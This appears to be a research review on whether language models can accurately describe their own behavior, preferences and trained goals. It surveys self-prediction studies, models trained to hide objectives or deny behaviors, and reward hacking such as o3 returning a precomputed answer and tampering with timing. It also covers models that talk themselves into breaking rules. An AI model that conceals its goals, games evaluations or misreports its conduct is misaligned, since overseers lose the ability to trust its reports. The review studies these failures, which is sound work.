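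Predicting a model's behavior from other models' average behavior (+0.53) requires running the same tests on those models, whereas asking a model about itself takes almost no effort. The average also failed to predict whether a model would break the airline's rules (−0.09), the behavior on which models differed most. But when a developer can't test a model directly, measuring similar models will usually predict its behavior better than asking it.

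Models might be able to predict sensitive behavior but not report it when asked directly. To test this, the researchers used a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. They gave some of the models a list of behaviors, with and without the sensitive item, and asked only how many they would engage in, so the models never had to admit to a particular behavior. The predictions were no better (a correlation of 0.00). Random answering doesn't explain the failure, because the models' answers were stable when the researchers repeated the questions.

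Answers based on the exact items did improve slightly on predictions from other models' behavior, mostly for demographic bias and for giving up right answers. This could reflect a small amount of self-knowledge or a better reading of the questions. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims before running the final tests. Nine of the 13 predicted outcomes held exactly, one held in part and three failed. One failed prediction was that self-knowledge would be clearest for forbidden tools and academic accuracy, so the final tests gave even less support for self-knowledge than the earlier ones.

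### Saying "never"

Asking models about themselves did consistently make them look better. Their estimates of harmful behavior were on average 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and 9 points lower when they were shown the exact items. They also predicted higher academic accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general, so they were not just giving lower numbers for everything.

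When given a description of the situation, every model said it would essentially never use a forbidden tool. This was true of GPT-5.5, and of Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on, throughout the final test. The other nine model configurations used the tools about 42% of the time on average. Because the models that misbehaved gave the same answer as those that didn't, the answer gave almost no evidence of what a model would do (the likelihood ratio was close to 1).

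Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out models whose behavior didn't vary, so the correlations don't count cases where a model said it would never do something and never did. Their results therefore show only that a well-behaved model's denial doesn't distinguish it from other models, not that the denial is false. The results also don't rule out that the best-behaved models recognized the tests and would act differently elsewhere.

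Models may mispredict their own behavior partly because of how they interpret the question. When asked in how many of 100 situations they would do something, they often answered zero, as if stating a rule ("I would not"). When asked the same about a typical assistant, they more often estimated a frequency. Describing the behavior more explicitly made this worse. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose overvalued wrong answers 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when it was told explicitly that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

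### Larger models and further training

The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between their self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher, though the uncertainty is wide (−0.12 to +0.17) and a modest improvement is possible. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behavior from the exact items, but it also helped them predict the behavior of AI agents in general. They seem to have become better at working out what an assistant would do with a question, without learning how they differ from other assistants. Blandfort and Pawar used at most a low reasoning setting, so longer reasoning might help more.

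The researchers also recorded how four models answered thousands of questions, then trained each model to predict its own answers. All four improved on topics that the training had left out. For instance, the correlation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from −0.17 to +0.72.

But the training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behavior and at 0.85 with its new behavior, so it was still partly describing how it behaved before training. The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to the nine evaluations.

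In a second version, models learned to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its descriptions of how it tends to behave and its actual behavior hardly changed, going from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that when a model processes a prompt, its internal computations already contain the information needed to predict its response. Under this hypothesis, no single computation contains how often the model does something across hundreds of situations, so training can only teach it that rate as a separate fact. If so, a system could describe itself more accurately by looking up records of its past behavior.

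### Why the studies disagree

Slama and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.98 between models' self-descriptions and their behavior, while Blandfort and Pawar found 0.04. One reason for the difference is how closely the question resembles the behavior. Preferring a charity and recommending it to a user are nearly the same judgment, but to predict how often it will break an airline's rules, a model must imagine a long conversation and estimate a frequency.

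The form of the answer also affects how well models predict their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar got a correlation of +0.22 when they asked in which of two situations a model was more likely to act in a certain way, compared with +0.04 when they asked for a percentage. Choosing between two situations doesn't require a model to report how often it misbehaves. This may partly explain why studies based on pairs tend to find more consistent preferences, though Mahajan and colleagues' results show that forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference where there is hardly any.

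The studies that find statements predictive also lack the control that asks about AI agents in general. This could matter a great deal because models share many preferences. Wang and colleagues found a typical correlation of about 0.79 between two models' rankings of types of question. If the five models that Slama and colleagues tested also shared most of their preferences among charities, a model's stated preferences might predict the other models' advice nearly as well as its own. The predictions would still be just as useful to someone who wants to know what advice a chatbot will give, but they would be weaker evidence that the model was reporting something about itself.

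Some of the disagreement comes from grouping different experiments together. Besides Slama and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar cite four studies as finding that stated preferences or values predict behavior in particular settings:

- Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, the result was that larger models' choices were stronger and more coherent. Coherent answers are not yet a match between answers and actions.
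- Chiu and colleagues connected values to risky behavior on a separate test. But Slama and colleagues point out that those values came from choices in dilemmas, and that the correlation was between models. It could show that models which favor certain values are riskier than others, but not that any model can say what it will do.
- Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) studied models' rankings of values, and Slama and colleagues place the work among studies of whether verbal preferences match choices that bear on AI welfare.
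- Richard Ren and colleagues (2026) studied ways of measuring something like pleasure and pain in AI systems.

The results are fairly consistent when the questions are considered separately. A model's statement about itself predicts its answer to a closely related question well. It is a much weaker predictor of how the model works on a task or behaves under pressure, and there is little evidence that it contains information specific to that model.

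### What could make self-descriptions generic?

Blandfort and Pawar think that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. They argue that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This is close to the argument's explanation that a model inherits the words for goals without whatever ties them to behavior. Their account would also explain why a model's answers about itself describe other models about as well, since developers train their models on much of the same writing.

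However, assistant training could produce the same pattern, since developers want similar things from their assistants. The Gemini model's estimate fell from 75% to zero when the test stayed the same and only the description became more incriminating. That looks more like a learned way of presenting itself than a gap in its knowledge. Models could still have inherited some of this self-flattery from human writing, where people often describe themselves too kindly.

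Comparing an assistant with its base model would help separate these causes. If the base model gives the same generic description when it writes as an assistant, the description probably came from the pretraining text. If the flat denials appear only after post-training, that training probably caused them. Blandfort and Pawar's results don't allow this comparison because their twelve entries were all finished assistants. Wang and colleagues list the absence of base models as a limitation for much the same reason.

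The results are also weak evidence against the idea that models describe themselves badly because they lack the lower rungs. If learning from reward were enough to tie words to behavior, we might expect heavily trained agents to describe themselves better than earlier chatbots do, but the frontier models showed no clear sign of this. The evidence is weak because the smaller models had also been through post-training, and nobody varied the amount of reward learning on its own. Still, the results fit the simpler explanation that models describe themselves badly because their training seldom checks their descriptions against their behavior.

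Models may have internal representations of their preferences that accurate self-descriptions could draw on. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026) trained probes on the activations of two models and found a direction that tracked which tasks they would choose, even as different prompts changed their preferences. A model could have such a representation and still not use it when asked what it prefers. Researchers could test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the model's statements change along with its choices.

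### A rate is not a goal

Blandfort and Pawar mostly measured how often a model does something, not what it is trying to achieve. A model could give up right answers at the same rate when users object whether it aims to please them, treats their objections as evidence that it was wrong, or has no steady goal at all.

Choices have a similar problem, because they depend on expectations as well as preferences. A model that recommends a biopsy might think cancer is likely, or it might think cancer is unlikely but consider a missed case very harmful. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this by asking the model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then working out which weighting of the possible errors would best explain both. Wang and colleagues report that the inferred preferences were only moderately coherent.

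A correlation of +0.04 counts against relying on a statement such as "I would never do that", which is about behavior. It doesn't show that models are ignorant of their goals, since a man can know that he wants to lose weight and have no idea how often he snacks.

The donation experiments come closer to testing a goal. If a model were actually trying to get money to the charities it prefers, it should have answered the competition questions more accurately when those charities stood to gain. Only two of the five models did so, and only slightly. The models' stated preferences predicted their advice very well, but their behavior in general doesn't seem organized around getting money to those charities. But a model might have a real preference that matters less to it than doing the user's task well, just as a conscientious accountant has favorite charities but does equally careful work for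 all of them.

The researchers in these experiments could compare a model's statements with what it chose and how often, but they couldn't check those statements against its actual goal because they didn't independently know what it was.

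## When a goal has been trained into a model, does the model report it?

Researchers who train a preference or goal into a model know what they trained it to do, so they can check what it says about itself. Nisbett and Wilson had the same advantage because they knew which students had memorized "ocean" and "moon". Training doesn't always produce what the researchers intended, so they also have to measure the model's behavior. If a model trained to take risks still chooses the safe option, its description of itself as cautious is accurate.

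A model can learn a goal from reward or by imitating examples of somebody pursuing it. The argument predicts that models will report goals less accurately if they learned them from reward. Many people in human writing take risks and also call themselves daring, so a model that learns to imitate their choices may also learn to describe itself that way. But a reward for passing tests doesn't depend on how the model describes itself.

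A model might fail to report a goal because it has no access to the goal, meaning that nothing connects what drives its choices to what produces its answers. It might also have been trained to deny the goal, or the goal might not be part of the character that answers the question. These explanations call for different remedies, and some experiments can distinguish between them.

### Macbeth's taste in condos

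Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth was always shopping for a condo, for example, and Thor for a refrigerator. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character chose the one with the higher value:

$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

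Here x_i is the option's score on attribute i, and w_i is the character's weight for that attribute, a random number between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight is −80 for ceiling height and 20 for floor area (invented figures), he will give up a lot of space to get a low ceiling.

The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights behind them. The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

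The models couldn't have relied on common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. When the researchers put the same questions to versions of the models without this training, the answers barely correlated with the trained models' weights (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations.

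Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, which raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. The models also got better at reporting preferences they had before any of this training. These results are more encouraging than those of Blandfort and Pawar, who trained models on records of the models' own behavior and got narrower gains.

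These results are a problem for the argument, because the models had learned a preference from choices alone and could partly describe it. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights. The preferences also belonged to characters the models were playing, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can report what it pursues when it speaks as itself.

### Risky bets and a secret word

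In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of risky choices without describing them as risky. When they asked the model how it would describe its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. The model trained on risky choices described itself correctly every time. One trained to write insecure code was correct in 82% to 85% of its answers to questions such as whether its code was vulnerable.

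The remaining experiment comes closest to testing a goal. The model learned to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word without saying it first or revealing the game. The researchers then asked the model which word it wanted the user to say, or asked for a movie title containing that word. The answers fit the secret word 66% to 72% of the time when it was "ring" and 56% to 68% of the time when it was "spring", depending on the training method.

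Bozoukov and colleagues also produced most of these self-descriptions without the trained parameters, by adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations. The training may therefore have done little more than make one theme, such as risk, more prominent. If so, the theme could cause the model both to choose gambles and to call itself risk-seeking, somewhat as thirst causes people both to drink and to say they are thirsty. But it could also make the model more likely to use the word "risk" about anything. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were unrelated, so these models don't seem to have one general ability to describe themselves.

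Self-descriptions can also change faster than behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then tried to repair the models with correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models that rated themselves as more harmful mostly were more harmful (rank correlation 0.79).

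But the repair lowered the models' ratings of their own harmfulness more than it lowered the harmfulness itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers measured harmfulness by the worst of ten answers to each question. The largest model's behavior returned almost to normal, but a developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair had worked.

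### Choosing first and reporting later

The best evidence that models sometimes lack access to their trained preferences comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026). It repeated the experiment with fictional characters on Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of the models learned to choose well, but only the largest came to report the new preferences accurately.

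Even the largest model took much longer to report its preferences than to act on them. Early in training, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but at only 0.25 with its reports. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Nobody had trained the model to report or hide anything, so its early failure can't have been a learned denial.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues found that the preferences had moved to earlier layers by the time the model could report them. They suspect that if a preference is stored too late in the series, the parts of the model that could put it into words can't use it. To test this, they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report its preferences. The model then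 reported them much more accurately. The examples were of the same kind as before, so the location of the preferences seems to have affected whether the model could report them.

The researchers also compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair made similar choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers measured how far each model relied on the same internal parts for choosing and for reporting, with 1 meaning the same pattern of reliance. The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The groups overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong. A model could also report its preferences correctly without relying on the parts it used to choose, much as people can guess correctly why they did something.

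So training on choices alone can link what a model says to what it chooses, without a body or any reward. This counts against the idea that only the lower rungs can supply such a link. But the link appeared late and only in large models. In the Gemma family, too, only the larger of two sizes reported accurately, though without the long delay. In one run, letting the Qwen3 model reason in writing before answering mostly removed its early failure.

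### When training teaches a model to deny

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams of investigators then tried to discover this objective. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, questioned an open copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3. The copy had learned 52 habits that the reward model supposedly favored, but it reported only two of them over 100 questions.

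Shenoy and colleagues then added an introspection adapter, a small set of parameters that they had trained on other models to make them describe what they had learned. With the adapter, the copy reported 16 habits, including one that nobody had taught it directly. But it never reported trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was supposed to be the objective behind all the habits.

This could mean that a model can report its habits more easily than the goal they serve. But the adapter had been trained only on models with a single behavior to report, so it may not have been suited to finding a purpose shared by many behaviors. The copy may also have had no goal, only 52 habits. The copy had been trained on documents, demonstrations and comparisons of answers, which could teach a model to act as if it wanted high scores without making it pursue them in new ways.

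Other models clearly had some access to their trained behaviors before further training taught them to deny having them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The models often admitted these behaviors at first, so the researchers trained them not to, and they then did so far less often. When one of these models doesn't admit a behavior, that is therefore poor evidence that it has no access to it.

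Even after this training, models that had learned a behavior from documents describing it admitted it more readily than models that had learned it from demonstrations. This would make sense if reporting a behavior depends on having words for it, since the documents supplied the words. But the models trained on documents may have just been repeating what they had read about themselves, like someone who knows he snores because his family told him.

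When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to the 56 AuditBench models, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. The information was evidently still in those models after they were trained not to admit it. However, adding the adapter is itself further training, and may extract information that the original model couldn't have used in an answer. The adapter also produces false claims. For a group of models that had not learned to underperform deliberately, about 16% of answers said that they were doing so.

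Models may still not answer honestly about their behavior even if they were never trained to deny it. Shenoy and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models that had learned various behaviors without being trained to deny them. Without the adapter, models of every size tested described their behavior correctly less than 10% of the time. The adapter raised this to 38% for the smallest model and 77% for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters.

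*Spilling the Beans* (2025) puts a hidden objective in the model's instructions, so the model has direct access to it. After training on 770 examples of admitting factual errors, models also admitted such objectives when questioned, even when their instructions told them not to. Training a model to admit mistakes can therefore also lead it to admit goals, at least when those goals are in its instructions.

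### Answers that leave out the hint

Models also leave things out of their explanations even when nobody has trained them to conceal anything. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before their final answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied cases in which this reasoning didn't mention a cue known to have changed the model's answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a larger experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models, covering 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. In 55.4% of these, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. So only about a third of the answers mentioned the hint, close to the proportion of people who mentioned the swinging cord in Maier's experiment.

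Lack of access can't explain the 55.4%, since the model had already written about the hint, but it might explain the 11.8%. However, like the stockings study, these experiments concern what influenced a choice, not the goal behind it.

### Goals that came from reward

Nearly all the preferences and behaviors described so far came from imitation or from reading descriptions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that all of its models learned from examples too, which is a limitation because dangerous behavior can also come from reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is about models that pursue reward, but even it built its three test models by imitation. Each learned to please users, a grader or OpenAI's leadership from records of a model that had been told to act that way.

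The best-known evidence about reward comes from models that exploit faulty scoring. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models that learned to do this in the company's training environments also became misaligned in other ways. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what several developers' models did and said. OpenAI's o3, for example, was asked to write a fast program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

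METR found that such models can explain why cheating is wrong and say they would never do it. But o3 cheated in every run of one task, though in only 0.7% of runs across a larger set. METR asked it ten times whether the plan for the fast program fit the user's intention, and it said no every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably said its exploits were what the user wanted. It also described its exploits openly while carrying them out.

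The model therefore judged a particular plan accurately even though its general promise was false, which is hard to explain as a complete lack of access. It might have had no access to how often it would cheat, as Blandfort and Pawar's results would suggest, but still have recognized cheating when it saw the plan. However, METR had not trained o3, so it could only infer that reward training had caused the behavior.

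*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which models learned from a reward that didn't quite match the intended task. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters came to exploit the mismatch 45% to 50% of the time. When asked directly, they could also describe what the faulty evaluator would accept. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did little of either. So reward training can produce behavior that a model is able to describe. But a model can explain how to fool an evaluator without reporting that it is trying to.

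### Imitation and reward compared

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, directly compared training by imitation with training by reward. He trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned to imitate recipes from which a program had removed these ingredients. Another wrote its own recipes and got a higher reward the more of the five it left out.

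| Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which the model said a chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The two versions avoided the ingredients about equally well, but the reward-trained one named fewer of them when asked what it avoided. Agarwal had expected the opposite, because he thought a model that had to work out the cause of its reward might form a more explicit idea of the rule. The result looks like what we would expect if the argument is right.

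The last row gives a simpler explanation. The reward went down whenever a banned word appeared, so the model learned to avoid writing "butter" even when describing what somebody else would cook. The training had therefore suppressed the words the model needed to report the rule accurately, which is a different problem from having no access to the rule.

The measure is also odd, because the untrained model scored highest even though it had no such rule to report and normally used the ingredients. Agarwal argues that access was not the problem, because the model predicted which ingredients it would leave out with 87.8% accuracy. But in that analysis the model left out garlic only 19% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a trained model that left out all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes. The 87.8% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report a learned rule.

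No published study appears to have trained the same goal into a model by imitation and by reward, and matched the resulting behavior, without also training the words the model would use to report the goal. That comparison would settle this part of the argument. Agarwal's experiment comes closest, but it used one small model and a ban on ingredients, which limits how a model can reach a goal but isn't itself a goal.

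### A character who keeps her principles

Reward can also change what a model does while its character stays much the same. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a written description of how it should behave. The constitution's rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking one of the rules.

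In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular format. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. The models with the constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. They reasoned that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way before 34% of its harmful answers after the same training.

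The persona explanation fits better, because nobody had trained these models to deny what they were doing, and they had enough access to their rules to argue about them. The character still described itself as avoiding harm, so the reasoning had to make a harmful answer look like something such a character would give. If asked only about its principles, it could have given a sincere answer that no longer predicted what it would do in that format. However, the evidence concerns reasoning before particular answers, and another language model decided which reasoning counted as making excuses.

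Khursheed and colleagues also trained models to follow the same rules, including one to prefer American companies, but gave them different motives. In one constitution, the motive was that the constitution assigned the rules, and in another it was that the rules served America's interests. When asked why it had made a choice, each model gave the motive from its constitution. By the usual test, these reports of what the researchers had trained in were accurate. But the motive made little difference to how easily the models learned to break their rules, or to how they behaved on tests of honesty and harmful conduct. A model can apparently learn to state a motive that has little influence on what it does.
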